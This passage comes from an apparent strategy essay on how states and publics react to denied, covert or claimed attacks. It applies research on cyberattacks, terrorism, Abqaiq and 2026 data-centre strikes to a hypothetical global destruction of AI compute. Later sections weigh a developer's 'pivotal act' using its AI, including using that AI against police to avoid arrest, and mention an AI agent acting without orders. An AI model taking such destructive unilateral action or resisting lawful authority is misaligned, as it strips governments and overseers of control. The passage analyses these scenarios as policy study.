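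Hedgecock and Sukin described attacks to members of the public and varied whether the attack was digital or physical, how much damage it did, how quickly the victim identified the attacker, and how certain the identification was. Covertness, meaning slow or uncertain attribution, affected support for retaliation most. People were also less likely to want retaliation for a physical attack if it was covert. Support for retaliation was high regardless of how much damage the attack did.

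The importance of certainty also depends on who the suspect is. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), 2,025 Americans compared scenarios with different suspects, levels of certainty and proposed responses. A typical question, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), compared a 70 per cent chance that China was guilty with a 40 per cent chance that Britain was. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the size of the drop depended on the suspect and on the participant's political party. After an ambiguous attack on AI compute, the public could therefore be patient with an ally and hostile to a rival, even if the evidence against each were equally weak.

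Researchers disagree about how much the damage affects public support for retaliation. In an experiment that randomly varied the features of a cyberattack, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans generally favoured retaliating in kind but were willing to go further as economic damage and casualties grew. Participants also wanted harsher retaliation against a state or a terrorist group than against individual hackers. In another experiment, 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, and only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation.

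A global attack would cause enormous economic loss but perhaps few direct deaths, and these findings conflict most over that kind of harm. The public would want severe retaliation if Leal and Musgrave are right, but the reaction might be milder if people respond to deaths rather than economic loss, at least until failures in hospitals or transport started to kill people.

People seem reluctant to support bombing in response to a cyberattack. *Americans recognize cyber threats are divided best response*, a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found that 85 per cent of Americans supported sanctions against countries that launch cyberattacks and 59 per cent supported hacking their government's computers, but only 41 per cent supported airstrikes on their military. Sukin and Hedgecock also asked about a real event, the SolarWinds hack, in which spies got into American government agencies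 through a supplier's software. They report in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* that the public was sceptical about retaliating even though politicians of both parties called for it. But the hack was espionage, and most Americans never noticed any damage.

### Officer cadets and the escalation ladder

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed future officers instead of the general public. They asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to imagine an attack on American forces in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or digital, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response, such as an armed attack, a cyberattack, sanctions or nothing.

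The more deniable the attack, the more often the cadets chose a response that went beyond it, but the less severe that response was. Sukin and Hedgecock explain both results with an escalation ladder like MAIM's. A victim who answers an attack on the second rung with one on the fourth has escalated, but has done less harm than a victim who answers an attack on the ninth rung with another on the ninth. Climbing a little is less risky near the bottom, where the other side's next move is unlikely to be catastrophic.

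Part of the result may come from how Sukin and Hedgecock measured escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from a covert method to an overt one, or from a covert opponent to an overt one. After an armed attack by the Iranian army, the method and the opponent were both already overt, which seems to have left the cadets little room to escalate. This problem does not affect the finding that responses to deniable attacks were milder.

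If the theory is right, deniability would do little to limit retaliation for a global attack on AI compute. Victims would tend to respond more mildly to deniable attacks because those attacks are usually small. An attack that stopped the world's AI services would be a severe escalation whether or not anyone admitted to it, and escalating even slightly further would be dangerous.

The 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor had to guess whether a state was behind them. The cadets are trained to think about deniable operations, and 58 per cent thought one was, although the scenario mentioned no state other than Somalia and the United States. Forty-four cadets named Iran, 29 named China and 20 named Russia.

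### What surveys cannot show about leaders

A survey participant answers once and faces no retaliation, while a president has to consider what the rival will do next, with advisers who will disagree about it. These differences can change the results. Researchers studied the effect of low-yield nuclear weapons with both a survey and an interactive wargame. The weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the trend weakened in the game.

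Participants also take the evidence as the researchers present it. If the text gives a 70 per cent chance that China is guilty, they don't have to judge whether the agency behind the figure is competent. Leaders do, and they also decide how much of the evidence the public sees. In a real crisis the government may be partly responsible for public doubt, so a survey that measures the effect of doubt cannot predict whether a leader will encourage it or try to remove it.

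Most of these participants were American, and in the denial experiments they judged an attack by a much weaker country. If the suspect were China, many might reject airstrikes whether it denied or claimed the attack. Chinese leaders face a different public, and Carson's theory suggests that they would also watch for signs of restraint in Washington, which no survey of Americans can measure.

### Whether silence could work after a global attack

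Most of the conditions that made silence work at Al Kibar would be missing after an attack on the world's AI compute. The damage would be public from the first hour. Companies would have to explain the failure to customers and shareholders. Their insurers would want to know whether it was an act of war, which many policies do not cover.

Many victims would also have to stay silent at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments have evidence against the same state and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty governments it is about 12 per cent. Governments could improve these odds by agreeing on what to say, but the agreement would have to include governments that distrust each other, and might have to include the attacker.

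Few of the victims would have Syria's reason to hide their loss. A state might conceal the destruction of a secret military AI project, or play down how much its armed forces depended on the lost chips. But it could not conceal the loss of commercial data centres, and would have no reason to be ashamed of owning them.

Carson's kind of collusion also requires each side to know who the other is. American officials could treat Moscow's secrecy as a sign of restraint because they knew the pilots were Soviet. If nobody had traced the attack on AI compute, the victims couldn't tell from the attacker's silence whether it wanted peace or was preparing another attack. Such collusion could work only once the attack had become an open secret, and even then the attacker would be trying to signal restraint after showing very little in the attack itself.

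States have often held back after cyberattacks, but they may not after an attack that disables AI compute worldwide. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes optimists, who argued that no cyberattack had yet led a state to respond with conventional weapons, and pessimists, who thought attacks were getting closer to causing death and major destruction outside wartime. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) think states rarely respond to a cyberattack with physical force because cyberattacks can do only limited harm. A worldwide loss of compute would remove that reason for restraint.

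Still, visible damage does not force a government to retaliate. In 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities, and the Saudi government could not hide the fires or its suspicions. Sukin and Hedgecock note that Iran denied involvement despite video evidence to the contrary. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States bombed Iran in response.

Governments could similarly gain time after a global attack by accepting an ambiguous explanation. They might announce an inquiry into a suspected software fault, which would let them postpone a decision about blame, as the inquiries into the Nord Stream explosions did. Victims often look for ways to avoid retaliating. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, who found that states use face-saving responses after cyberattacks even when they are highly confident about who attacked them.

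The Hugging Face breach showed that an AI system can act without orders, so blaming one would be a more believable excuse than blaming an accident. If the victim suspected a rival state, it could still publicly treat the attack as a loss of control over an AI system and ask that state to help prevent another. The rival could agree without confessing. Both sides might be lying, but the excuse would give investigators time to work and armed forces time to stand down.

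The excuse would probably not last long. In the oil tanker experiment, a denial lost most of its effect once people saw strong evidence. After a global attack, companies and rival governments would hold much of the evidence and could publish it. If they did, a leader who had called the attack an accident while privately blaming China would have to explain both the deception and the lack of a response. A government would also struggle to keep up the story if the attacker claimed the attack and proved it.

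## False, delayed and private claims of responsibility

An attacker can also confess privately to a few governments, wait years before saying anything, or let an anonymous official or an allied group speak for it. People who had nothing to do with an attack sometimes claim it.

*Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) examines why some states and hackers claim attacks when they could stay hidden. Hackers nearly always have to hide their preparations, because a victim who knows about the flaw they plan to use can repair it. Admitting the attack afterwards is a political choice that depends largely on whether the attacker needs the victim to do something. A spy who has copied files or a saboteur who only wanted to break a machine needs nothing more from the victim. An attacker who wants to coerce somebody has a reason to claim responsibility, because people take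 a threat more seriously from someone who has already carried one out.

In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski applies similar reasoning to Russia's alleged interference in the 2016 American election. He says Russia wanted to influence events rather than draw attention to a cause, so it had little to gain from claiming responsibility. Doubt about who was responsible also made it harder for the United States to take a firm position.

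By this reasoning, an attacker would stay silent if it only wanted to destroy the world's AI compute, but would have to consider telling someone it was responsible if it hoped to change what governments did next.

### Telling governments in private

An attacker can reveal itself only to the victim, by leaving a recognisable signature in its code or making contact quietly. Poznansky and Perkoski think this makes coercion more likely to succeed, because a government can give in without losing face. But the attacker gives up most of the reputation that a public claim would bring.

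A private claim would be most valuable if two powers were about to fight over an attack that neither had carried out. The real attacker could tell both without humiliating either in public. But if it told only Washington, and Beijing found out weeks later, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the United States had been part of the plan. If it told every government that had lost data centres, somebody would probably leak the claim.

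Nobody knows how often private admissions work. Outsiders can't tell a government that doesn't know who attacked it from one that is pretending not to know. A victim that has secretly given in also looks much like one that changed its policy for its own reasons.

### What a secret act can communicate

Some political scientists think an attacker can send a message without admitting to the attack. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that leaders have used covert action to show rivals what they intend, and mention Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an example. Their case studies are the Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

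O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, sets out their three reasons why a rival might take such a message seriously. The state has spent money and equipment that it can't get back. It has accepted the danger that the rival will escalate. And its leaders have risked trouble at home, which suggests they are more determined than their domestic opponents.

O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive overall but notes that a rival could draw the opposite conclusion from each of these facts. Covert action usually costs less and carries less risk than open action, so a rival may decide that the state was not committed enough to act openly. She counts 66 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and six open ones. She argues that the stakes in most of the covert cases were too low to justify an invasion. She also asks how the target would know that a secret operation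 is meant as a message.

After an attack destroyed the world's AI compute, the attacker's willingness to take risks would be obvious, but its purpose would be much less clear. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe could cause the same damage as a state preparing for war, and governments would plan for the second possibility. The attacker would have to explain its purpose, and governments would have little reason to trust the explanation unless they knew who was giving it.

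### Late, anonymous and borrowed claims

Foreign governments knew that Israel was responsible for the strike on Al Kibar long before Israel admitted it. They learned from the admission only that Israel was now willing to defend the strike in public. A government that waits until its responsibility is widely known can choose a moment when retaliation is unlikely and still take credit. But after years of denials, other governments will be slower to believe its next denial.

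Waiting to claim responsibility would be far more dangerous if governments were still blaming each other. An attacker that came forward after six months would have to answer for any sanctions or military strikes against innocent countries in the meantime. OpenAI avoided a small version of this problem by quickly announcing its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach, but it was admitting to an accident, which is much easier than admitting to a deliberate attack.

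Governments can also let officials talk anonymously, as current and former American officials did about Stuxnet. The United States gained a reputation for being able to build such a worm and never had to defend the operation officially. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous official had permission to make the claim. The Justice Department treated the Stuxnet disclosures as a crime.

The hackers who attacked Sony in 2014 used an invented name, the Guardians of Peace, and demanded that the company cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. North Korea denied any connection. Sony could take the hackers seriously without knowing who they were, because it could see that they had its emails and financial records. Poznansky and Perkoski consider this blackmail partly successful. But it relied on stolen data, and somebody who had destroyed the world's AI chips would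 have nothing comparable to give back. The attacker could explain their motive in an anonymous message, but a hostile government could have written the same message.

A sponsor can also let an ally claim the attack. The public then has a culprit, the sponsor can keep denying involvement, and the ally looks more powerful than it is. This fails if investigators find that the ally could not have carried out the attack.

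### How often terrorists claim their attacks

Most research on claims of responsibility concerns terrorists, who claim far fewer attacks than their reputation for seeking publicity suggests. They claimed 61 per cent of attacks in the 1970s but only 14.5 per cent from the late 1990s to 2004, according to American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014). Small Wars Journal reports that by 2019 they claimed fewer than 10 per cent. Even some of the deadliest attacks went unclaimed, such as the 1994 bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, which killed 85 people.

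An unclaimed attack may still have an obvious suspect. In *When to take credit for terrorism*, Kearns (2019) studied attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that about half of the unclaimed ones had been linked to a specific group.

Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, argue that groups leave some attacks unclaimed because leaders and their fighters disagree over targets. Attacks on civilians often lose a group popular support and make the other side less willing to compromise. Leaders tend to know this, but inexperienced fighters may attack civilians anyway because civilians are easier targets. The leaders then disown the attack. In a sample of nearly 22,000 attacks, groups claimed 16.45 per cent of those on military and government targets and 11.58 per cent of those on civilians. After allowing for other differences between the attacks,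 Abrahms and Conrad estimate that groups were 29 per cent less likely to claim an attack on civilians.

The Taliban followed the same pattern. Between 2001 and 2011 they claimed 42 per cent of their attacks on military and government targets but only 27 per cent of those on civilians. In 2013 their leaders denied an attack on the Red Cross in Jalalabad, which Abrahms and Conrad say Taliban fighters had carried out against orders. But they willingly claimed attacks by the Haqqani network, an allied group, on Afghan and NATO bases.

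The figures cannot show whether a leader opposed an attack or ordered it and regretted the result. Abrahms and Conrad point to captured letters and internal rules in which leaders tell fighters to spare civilians, so at least some of the opposition seems sincere. In either case, leaders decide whether to claim an attack after seeing how people react. Someone who attacked the world's AI compute might intend to claim it, then keep quiet because patients had died when hospital systems failed. The head of a company could also disown an attack by blaming employees or an AI system.

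*Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) describes groups that claim attacks they did not commit, carry out attacks in a rival's name, or blame a rival for somebody else's attack. It also counts silence as a lie. A group may make a false claim to seem more dangerous, or to stop a competitor from getting the credit. Among the attacks for which they had this information, Abrahms and Conrad found competing claims for 15 per cent of those on military and government targets and 9 per cent of those on civilian targets. These percentages rest on only 74 disputed attacks, but they fit the idea that groups compete to claim attacks they expect their supporters to admire.

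It is less clear whether groups are more likely to claim very destructive attacks. Kearns found that groups were more likely to claim attacks that killed more people, even when the victims were civilians. Abrahms and Conrad found that the effect of deaths disappeared once they accounted for the groups' characteristics.

Companies and states have different reasons to claim an attack or stay silent. Poznansky and Perkoski expect political hackers such as the Syrian Electronic Army, which put its logo on websites it had broken into, to claim attacks more often than states do. Few people know what such groups can do until they claim an attack, and their members are hard to find. A state has less need to prove its strength and, like a company, cannot hide from retaliation.

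A terrorist group also expects to attack again and wants recruits, while an attacker who had ended AI development with one act might need neither a reputation nor followers. And most of the attacks in these databases were small. So the share of attacks that terrorists claim is not an estimate of the chance that somebody would claim a global attack on AI compute.

### The attack on Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities, Abqaiq and Khurais. Production by the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, fell overnight from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million. The Houthis, an armed movement that controlled much of northern Yemen and was at war with a Saudi-led coalition, soon said they had carried out the attack with ten drones. Within hours of the attack, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran and said there was no evidence that the attack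 had come from Yemen.

At another press conference four days later, the Houthis said they had launched the drones from three places and had used a new model, which they would soon show to the public. A UN panel that monitors sanctions on Yemen noted in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020) that they had still not shown it.

The panel inspected the damage and debris and counted at least 25 weapons: 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. They had arrived from the north, although Yemen is to the south. The weapons did not rule out the Houthis, because the same types had apparently flown from Yemen in other attacks that year. The panel therefore estimated their range from the fuel they carried, the rate at which they burned it and their speed.

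The drone's tank held 25 litres and its engine burned about 8.2 litres an hour, so it could fly for about three hours and cover 540 to 630 kilometres at 180 to 210 kilometres an hour. A government told the panel that the drone had a second tank, which would have increased its range to 900 kilometres at most. The cruise missiles could fly about 800 kilometres. Houthi territory was roughly 1,000 kilometres from Khurais and 1,200 from Abqaiq.

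The panel concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack. It called its method very rough, and it had not been able to inspect items such as flight recorders despite repeated requests to Saudi Arabia. But even by its most generous estimates, the weapons' range was at least 200 kilometres too short, and a detour to approach from the north would have used more fuel.

The panel disproved the Houthi claim, but this did not prove that Iran was guilty, and The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* points out that the panel did not blame Iran. The United States cited the panel's findings to support its own conclusion that Iran was responsible, which Britain, France and Germany shared, according to the research organisation Crisis Group. Saudi Arabia also blamed Iran, according to Nichols (2020) in *UN investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack*. In June 2020 the United Nations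 found that the missiles were of Iranian origin but still did not accuse Iran of carrying out the attack, Gulf Business (2020) noted. Iran's foreign minister said the United States had coerced UN officials into relying on forged documents.

Saudi Arabia announced that it would replace the lost oil from its reserves and finish the repairs within weeks, and it did not retaliate with force. The Saudi and American governments later used the UN findings to argue for keeping restrictions on arms sales to Iran. After the attack, the Houthis offered Saudi Arabia a ceasefire, which both sides broadly observed, and by the end of the year both said publicly that they were in talks.

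If the Houthis claimed the attack to protect Iran, they failed to convince Washington for even a day. The claim may still have helped them, because they could negotiate as though they had just cut Saudi oil production by more than half. It also gave Saudi Arabia someone other than Iran to negotiate with. But the panel does not connect the talks to the claim, and the Houthis' real attacks that year had already given Saudi Arabia reason to talk.

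### Proving a claim

After an anonymous attack on the world's AI compute, militants might falsely claim responsibility to become famous, or a weak state might do so to make others fear it. Investigators would have to judge what software each claimant might secretly possess, because they could not refute the claims with physical evidence such as the size of a weapon's fuel tank. The real attacker would therefore have trouble distinguishing its claim from the false ones.

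A bare claim of responsibility proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose observers initially put the chance that a certain group carried out an attack at 1 per cent. They think the group would be 50 per cent likely to claim the attack if it were guilty and 10 per cent likely if it were not. If the group claims the attack, the probability that it is guilty rises to only about 5 per cent. If it then reveals a detail that the attacker would certainly know and an innocent group would have only a 1 per cent chance of knowing, the probability rises to about 83 per cent.

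An attacker who tried to prove responsibility by explaining how the attack worked would help companies repair the flaw, but could also help other attackers exploit it first. The explanation might not prove who carried out the attack, since an investigator, a former employee or a thief could know the same facts. The files stolen from Sony proved that the Guardians of Peace had been inside the company's network, but not who they were.

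A claimant could convince most people that it was responsible by announcing a second attack in advance and then carrying it out. But all governments would then know that the attacker could still reach their systems. An attacker trying to frighten governments might welcome this, while one trying to persuade them that the danger was over would be much harder to believe.

A company could offer safer proof by opening its offices to foreign inspectors and handing over its records and the AI system it had used. This would reveal its secrets and expose its staff to arrest, and its own government might not allow the inspection. Rival governments might still suspect the company of taking the blame for someone else, as Washington suspected the Houthis of doing. If an American developer truthfully said it had acted alone, officials in Beijing could accept all the technical evidence and still believe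 that the White House had ordered the attack.

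## Retaliation against an attacker who claims the act

Once governments believe a claim, they can stop looking for the attacker and decide how to respond. They no longer run much risk of punishing an innocent country, a risk that would hold many of them back after an unclaimed attack. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a cautious defender might retaliate only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. A proven claim would make that defender, and almost any other, sure enough to retaliate.

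A claim also makes it harder for the victim to do nothing. Edwards and colleagues reason that a victim who knows the attacker but has no good way to hurt it will keep quiet, unless silence would do the victim more harm than a futile accusation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silence would do a government 4 units of harm and a futile accusation 6, so it keeps quiet. If the attacker then publicly claims the attack, the harm from silence might rise to 9, because voters would know that the government knows who did it. The government would then have to respond, even though the attacker is no easier to hurt.

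In the experiment about sunken oil tankers, Americans wanted a harsher response to a claimed attack than to a denied one mainly when the evidence against Iran was weak. A claim would therefore probably change public opinion most in the first days or weeks after an attack. After a convincing investigation, a claim would add an insult, but people would mostly already believe that the attacker was responsible.

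After an unclaimed attack, the victims would divide their suspicion among several countries and perhaps a company. If the attacker claimed the act, all the victims would turn against it. Suppose that each of twenty victim governments has a 5 per cent chance of responding with force. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real governments would consult each other, and each might prefer to leave the risk to another, so the true figure could be much lower. But consultation would also help them agree on sanctions, which work better when many countries join.

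Claiming an attack lets the attacker negotiate, which an anonymous attacker can't do. The victims know whom to ask for compensation, for access to the AI system behind the attack, or for an assurance that the attack is over. Whether they would rather negotiate or retaliate depends a great deal on who the claimant is.

### States and coalitions as claimants

Forceful retaliation against a state with nuclear weapons can be very dangerous. Victims could still expel the attacker's diplomats, freeze its assets and cut off trade. They could also attack a target of limited value and hope that the attacker would not escalate. They would be less likely to attempt anything that threatened the attacker's survival. A victim that also had nuclear weapons would have more choices, but it would know that the attacker had just disabled an important part of its economy and might be able to do more damage.

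Some of the anger would come from the attacker's own country. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so if the American government claimed the attack, it would be admitting that it had destroyed the property of some of its richest citizens. They could sue the government and fund its opponents' election campaigns. Foreign governments might wait to see whether American courts and voters punished the leaders who gave the order.

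Members of a coalition can share the consequences. If the coalition included the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, the two countries best able to retaliate would both be attackers. The remaining victims would be weaker, and sanctions against both of the world's largest economies would hurt the countries that imposed them.

But a coalition also gives its victims a choice of targets. They could concentrate their retaliation on the smallest member, or on the one that depends most on their trade, to try to make it leave. That member might say it had joined a treaty about inspections and never agreed to an attack. Its denial would be harder to believe if the members had signed a public agreement on when they would use force.

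### A company and its home state

A company is much easier to punish than a state, because police can reach its staff, offices and bank accounts without starting a war. Other countries could arrest employees who travelled abroad and take over the company's foreign subsidiaries. But the most important decisions would be up to the government of the country where the company had its headquarters, servers and senior staff.

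That government could arrest the people responsible on the day of the announcement. Destroying other people's computers is already a crime in most countries, and a public claim is close to a confession. The accused would probably argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm, and some jurors might agree. Before any trial, officials would urgently need to know whether the attack was over and whether the company's AI system was still doing anything. The people under arrest might be the only ones who could tell them, so prosecutors might have to offer leniency in exchange for help.

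The government would also want the AI system. It would be evidence, and engineers might need it to understand the damage. It might also be the most powerful AI still running, which would tempt any government to keep it. Officers who raided the company's offices could not easily be sure they had found every copy.

A rival power would find it hard to tell whether this seizure was a response to the attack or part of a plan. Suppose an American developer disabled the world's AI compute and the American government took over its system a day later. Washington might call this law enforcement, but officials in Beijing would see that China had lost its chips and that the United States government now controlled the system that had destroyed them. Arrests would do little to reassure them, because a government that had ordered the attack could arrest a few engineers for show. Letting foreign inspectors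 question the staff and examine the system, or watch its destruction, would be more convincing, because a guilty government would have much more to fear from that.

Other countries would want to try the suspects themselves. The Nord Stream case shows how much extradition can depend on where a suspect is. Italy handed one man over to Germany, while a Polish court refused to hand over another. After a global attack, dozens of countries might ask for the same few people. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so a developer's home state could refuse the most important request without breaking any agreement. It could also try the suspects at home, but foreign victims might see a short sentence as protection for the suspects.

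Sanctions would probably do little to the company. An AI developer earns its money from services that run on chips, and a successful attack would destroy those chips and most of the business with them. Governments could freeze whatever money was left and ban the executives from travelling. To achieve more, they would have to sanction the company's home state until it cooperated.

Retaliating with force would be even more dangerous. If a missile were fired at a company's offices in California, the American government would have to treat it as an attack on the United States, whatever it thought of the company. A developer in a nuclear state would therefore get some protection from that state's nuclear weapons, even if no one had decided to protect it. A developer in a small country would have much less protection, and a powerful victim might send soldiers to seize its staff and system if the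 local police were slow to act.

The home state might even protect the company that claimed the attack. Its leaders might believe the company had prevented a catastrophe, want its staff to work for them, or fear what it could do next. Other victims would probably treat a government that protected the attackers as their accomplice, even if the law was less clear on when a state is responsible for a company's act. Suspicion of complicity would grow with each day that passed without an arrest, so an innocent government would have a strong reason to act quickly.

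### Would arrest defeat the purpose of a pivotal act?

Early readers of Yudkowsky's example about burning all GPUs objected to the whole idea because they expected the developer's home government to arrest its team and seize its system. If that happened, the attack would have stopped every other AI project but left the most capable remaining system with one government, whose officials might not share the developer's caution.

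Yudkowsky usually replies that the example is only an illustration and that he does not advocate it. This does not answer the objection about arrest, because a developer that carried out one of the acts he does take seriously would probably face arrest too.

An AI could be just strong enough to disable the world's data centres and still be unable to stop a police raid. A defender of pivotal acts could reply that an AI able to destroy chips in every country could also keep police out of a building. That may be true of an AI with the nanomachines Yudkowsky imagines, but it is less obvious for a weaker system, and he calls his example a mild overestimate of the power required.

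Resisting arrest would also change how governments saw the attack. A developer that destroyed machines and then surrendered could say that it had only wanted to stop a dangerous technology. If it used its AI against the police, its government would be facing an armed rebellion and would probably call in the army. Foreign governments that had been willing to listen to the company's reasons would now see it as an organisation that accepted no authority but its own. Avoiding arrest permanently would take far more than a single attack, because the developer would have to become something like a government.

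The objection is weaker if the developer acts with its government's approval, because its staff would not then be arrested. But other powers would respond as if the state itself had claimed the attack. The objection is also weaker if the developer cares only about gaining time, because its staff might accept prison and the loss of their system if the chips took years to replace. They would then be relying on the government that seized the system to use it more carefully than the developers they had just stopped.

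### Provoking others before the attack

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act provokes other people. An organisation that plans to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force gives others a reason to distrust it before it acts. Critch would prefer a change that many people and institutions bring about together.

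A rival developer that learned of a company's plan to destroy its equipment might speed up its work in the hope of becoming too strong to stop. It might also refuse to share safety research with that company. A government that took the plan seriously could send in the police before the attack. Employees who disagreed with the plan might leave and tell others what they knew.

Hendrycks and colleagues appear to recommend the opposite. Under MAIM, each state wants its rivals to know that it is ready to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, because this knowledge is supposed to restrain them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a MAIM threat is conditional and a state can avoid sabotage by giving up its bid. A developer planning a pivotal act intends to stop all the others whatever they do, so a rival could not save its chips by being careful. Rivals would therefore have no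 reason to comply, as they would with a MAIM threat, and would have reasons only to race, hide or strike first.

If a developer kept its intention secret to avoid provoking anyone and the secret came out, other people would trust it even less, and they would wonder whether every company that talked about safety had a similar plan. Critch's argument therefore also applies to covert attackers. An attacker who plans to claim the act afterwards has an additional problem, because nobody will have heard its reasons before then.

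### Iran's strikes on Amazon

In 2026, armed forces struck data centres in two wars, and governments openly defended the strikes. These strikes are the closest real cases to a claimed attack on AI compute, although none of the attackers said it wanted to stop AI development.

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged a third in Bahrain. Mint reports that the strikes disrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water damaged more equipment. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the affected sites. Most customers had been able to resume work elsewhere from backups or copies.

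Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they intended to attack, including some belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*. The Guards cited the killing of Iranians to justify some of their strikes, but after another attack on Amazon on 21 July, Iran said the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

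Mehr, an Iranian news agency, later called the strikes justified and legitimate, saying the data centres had supported American military operations. It accepted that military importance does not make every data centre a lawful target. An attacker that destroyed all the world's AI compute would need a much broader defence, since most of the victims would have had no part in any war against it.

The United States responded by firing on an Iranian data centre, according to iDNES.cz. Taiwan's United Daily News, citing CNN, reported after the July strike that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region.

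The Gulf strikes damaged an American company's property in the Emirates and Bahrain, and it was the United States that hit an Iranian data centre. If governments behaved the same way after a global attack, both the host country and the owner's home country could respond to the destruction of a single building. American companies own so much of the world's AI compute that the United States would have a reason to respond to damage in dozens of countries.

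### Russia's strikes on Ukraine and the reply

Russian forces struck Ukrainian data centres in late September. One attack, on 23 September, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Antoniuk counts at least six damaged data centres. *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports eight or more in Kyiv alone.

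The attack of 23 September destroyed a data centre of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost. It affected only about one in twenty of MiroHost's customers, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine published in translation. Russia's defence ministry said the data centres it attacked helped process and transmit intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces.

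Ukraine responded about two weeks later. On the night of 7 October, its drones set fire to a data centre in Sasovo owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, which had to shut it down. The Moscow Times describes this as the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022. On 9 October a second attack damaged part of a Yandex data centre in Kaluga, and over the following weekend a third forced the company's site in Vladimir to close completely.

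These strikes were more closely connected to AI development than the ones in the Gulf. The Sasovo site reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models, and the third was in Vladimir. Yandex did not say whether the attacks had damaged any of the supercomputers. The three data centres had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk. That is roughly 1% of the power that the world's AI chips need, and much of that capacity served ordinary computing.

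Customers immediately had trouble with email, taxis and payments, and some could not use their smart-home devices. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers in the middle of the year, but the company did not disclose how many lost service. Yandex arranged for three competitors to take in customers who needed to move. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes, which could leave customers to bear their own losses.

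President Zelensky acknowledged the attacks within days. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters. Other translations render the phrase as a "mirror response". He said Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and was still doing so. An anonymous official said Ukraine wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game, according to the Armenian outlet Mitk.

The attacks soon spread beyond Yandex. In mid-October, Ukrainian drones struck a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior executive said the strike would not affect the bank's operations, and Mint describes the site as still under construction. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that by 23 October drones had also hit a server farm used by the social network VKontakte, and that experts thought repairs could take months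 or years. Oleg Shakirov, who studies cyber policy, said nobody really knew how bad the damage was. He expected Russia to struggle to replace the equipment, most of which it would have to import despite sanctions and high demand elsewhere.

Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, called the attack on Yandex unprecedented and said his ministry was discussing with the Defence Ministry how to protect the company's sites.

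### What a claim did in these wars

In both wars, a strike on data centres that the attacker openly defended led to a strike on the attacker's own data centres. The claims did not necessarily cause the retaliation, because all the parties were already at war and each knew who was bombing it. Kyiv would have blamed Moscow for the missiles of 23 September even if the Russian defence ministry had never mentioned them. Isolating the effect of a claim would require a similar but unacknowledged strike in the same war, and even then the victim would have had only one serious suspect.

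Iran openly attacked the property of an American company and Ukraine openly attacked data centres inside Russia, although the United States and Russia have nuclear weapons and Iran and Ukraine do not. A nuclear state that claimed a global attack could therefore not count on its arsenal to stop every limited reply. But Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years and had less to lose than a country at peace, which might be far more cautious about bombing a nuclear power.

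Ukraine could also answer Russia's strikes on data centres with strikes on data centres, which Zelensky could present as a fair exchange, although the Ukrainian response soon spread beyond one company. After the loss of the world's AI compute, victims would have little AI compute left to destroy in return. They would have to target ports, factories, bank accounts or military bases instead, and the claimant might regard any of these as an escalation.

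The reason an attacker gives may matter as much as the claim. An attacker that says "We respond in kind" implies that its strikes could end if the other side stopped attacking. An attacker that wanted to prevent dangerous AI could not easily offer such terms, because its victims had not attacked it. It could promise to leave them alone if they never rebuilt their data centres, but many governments would see that as a second threat.

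### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

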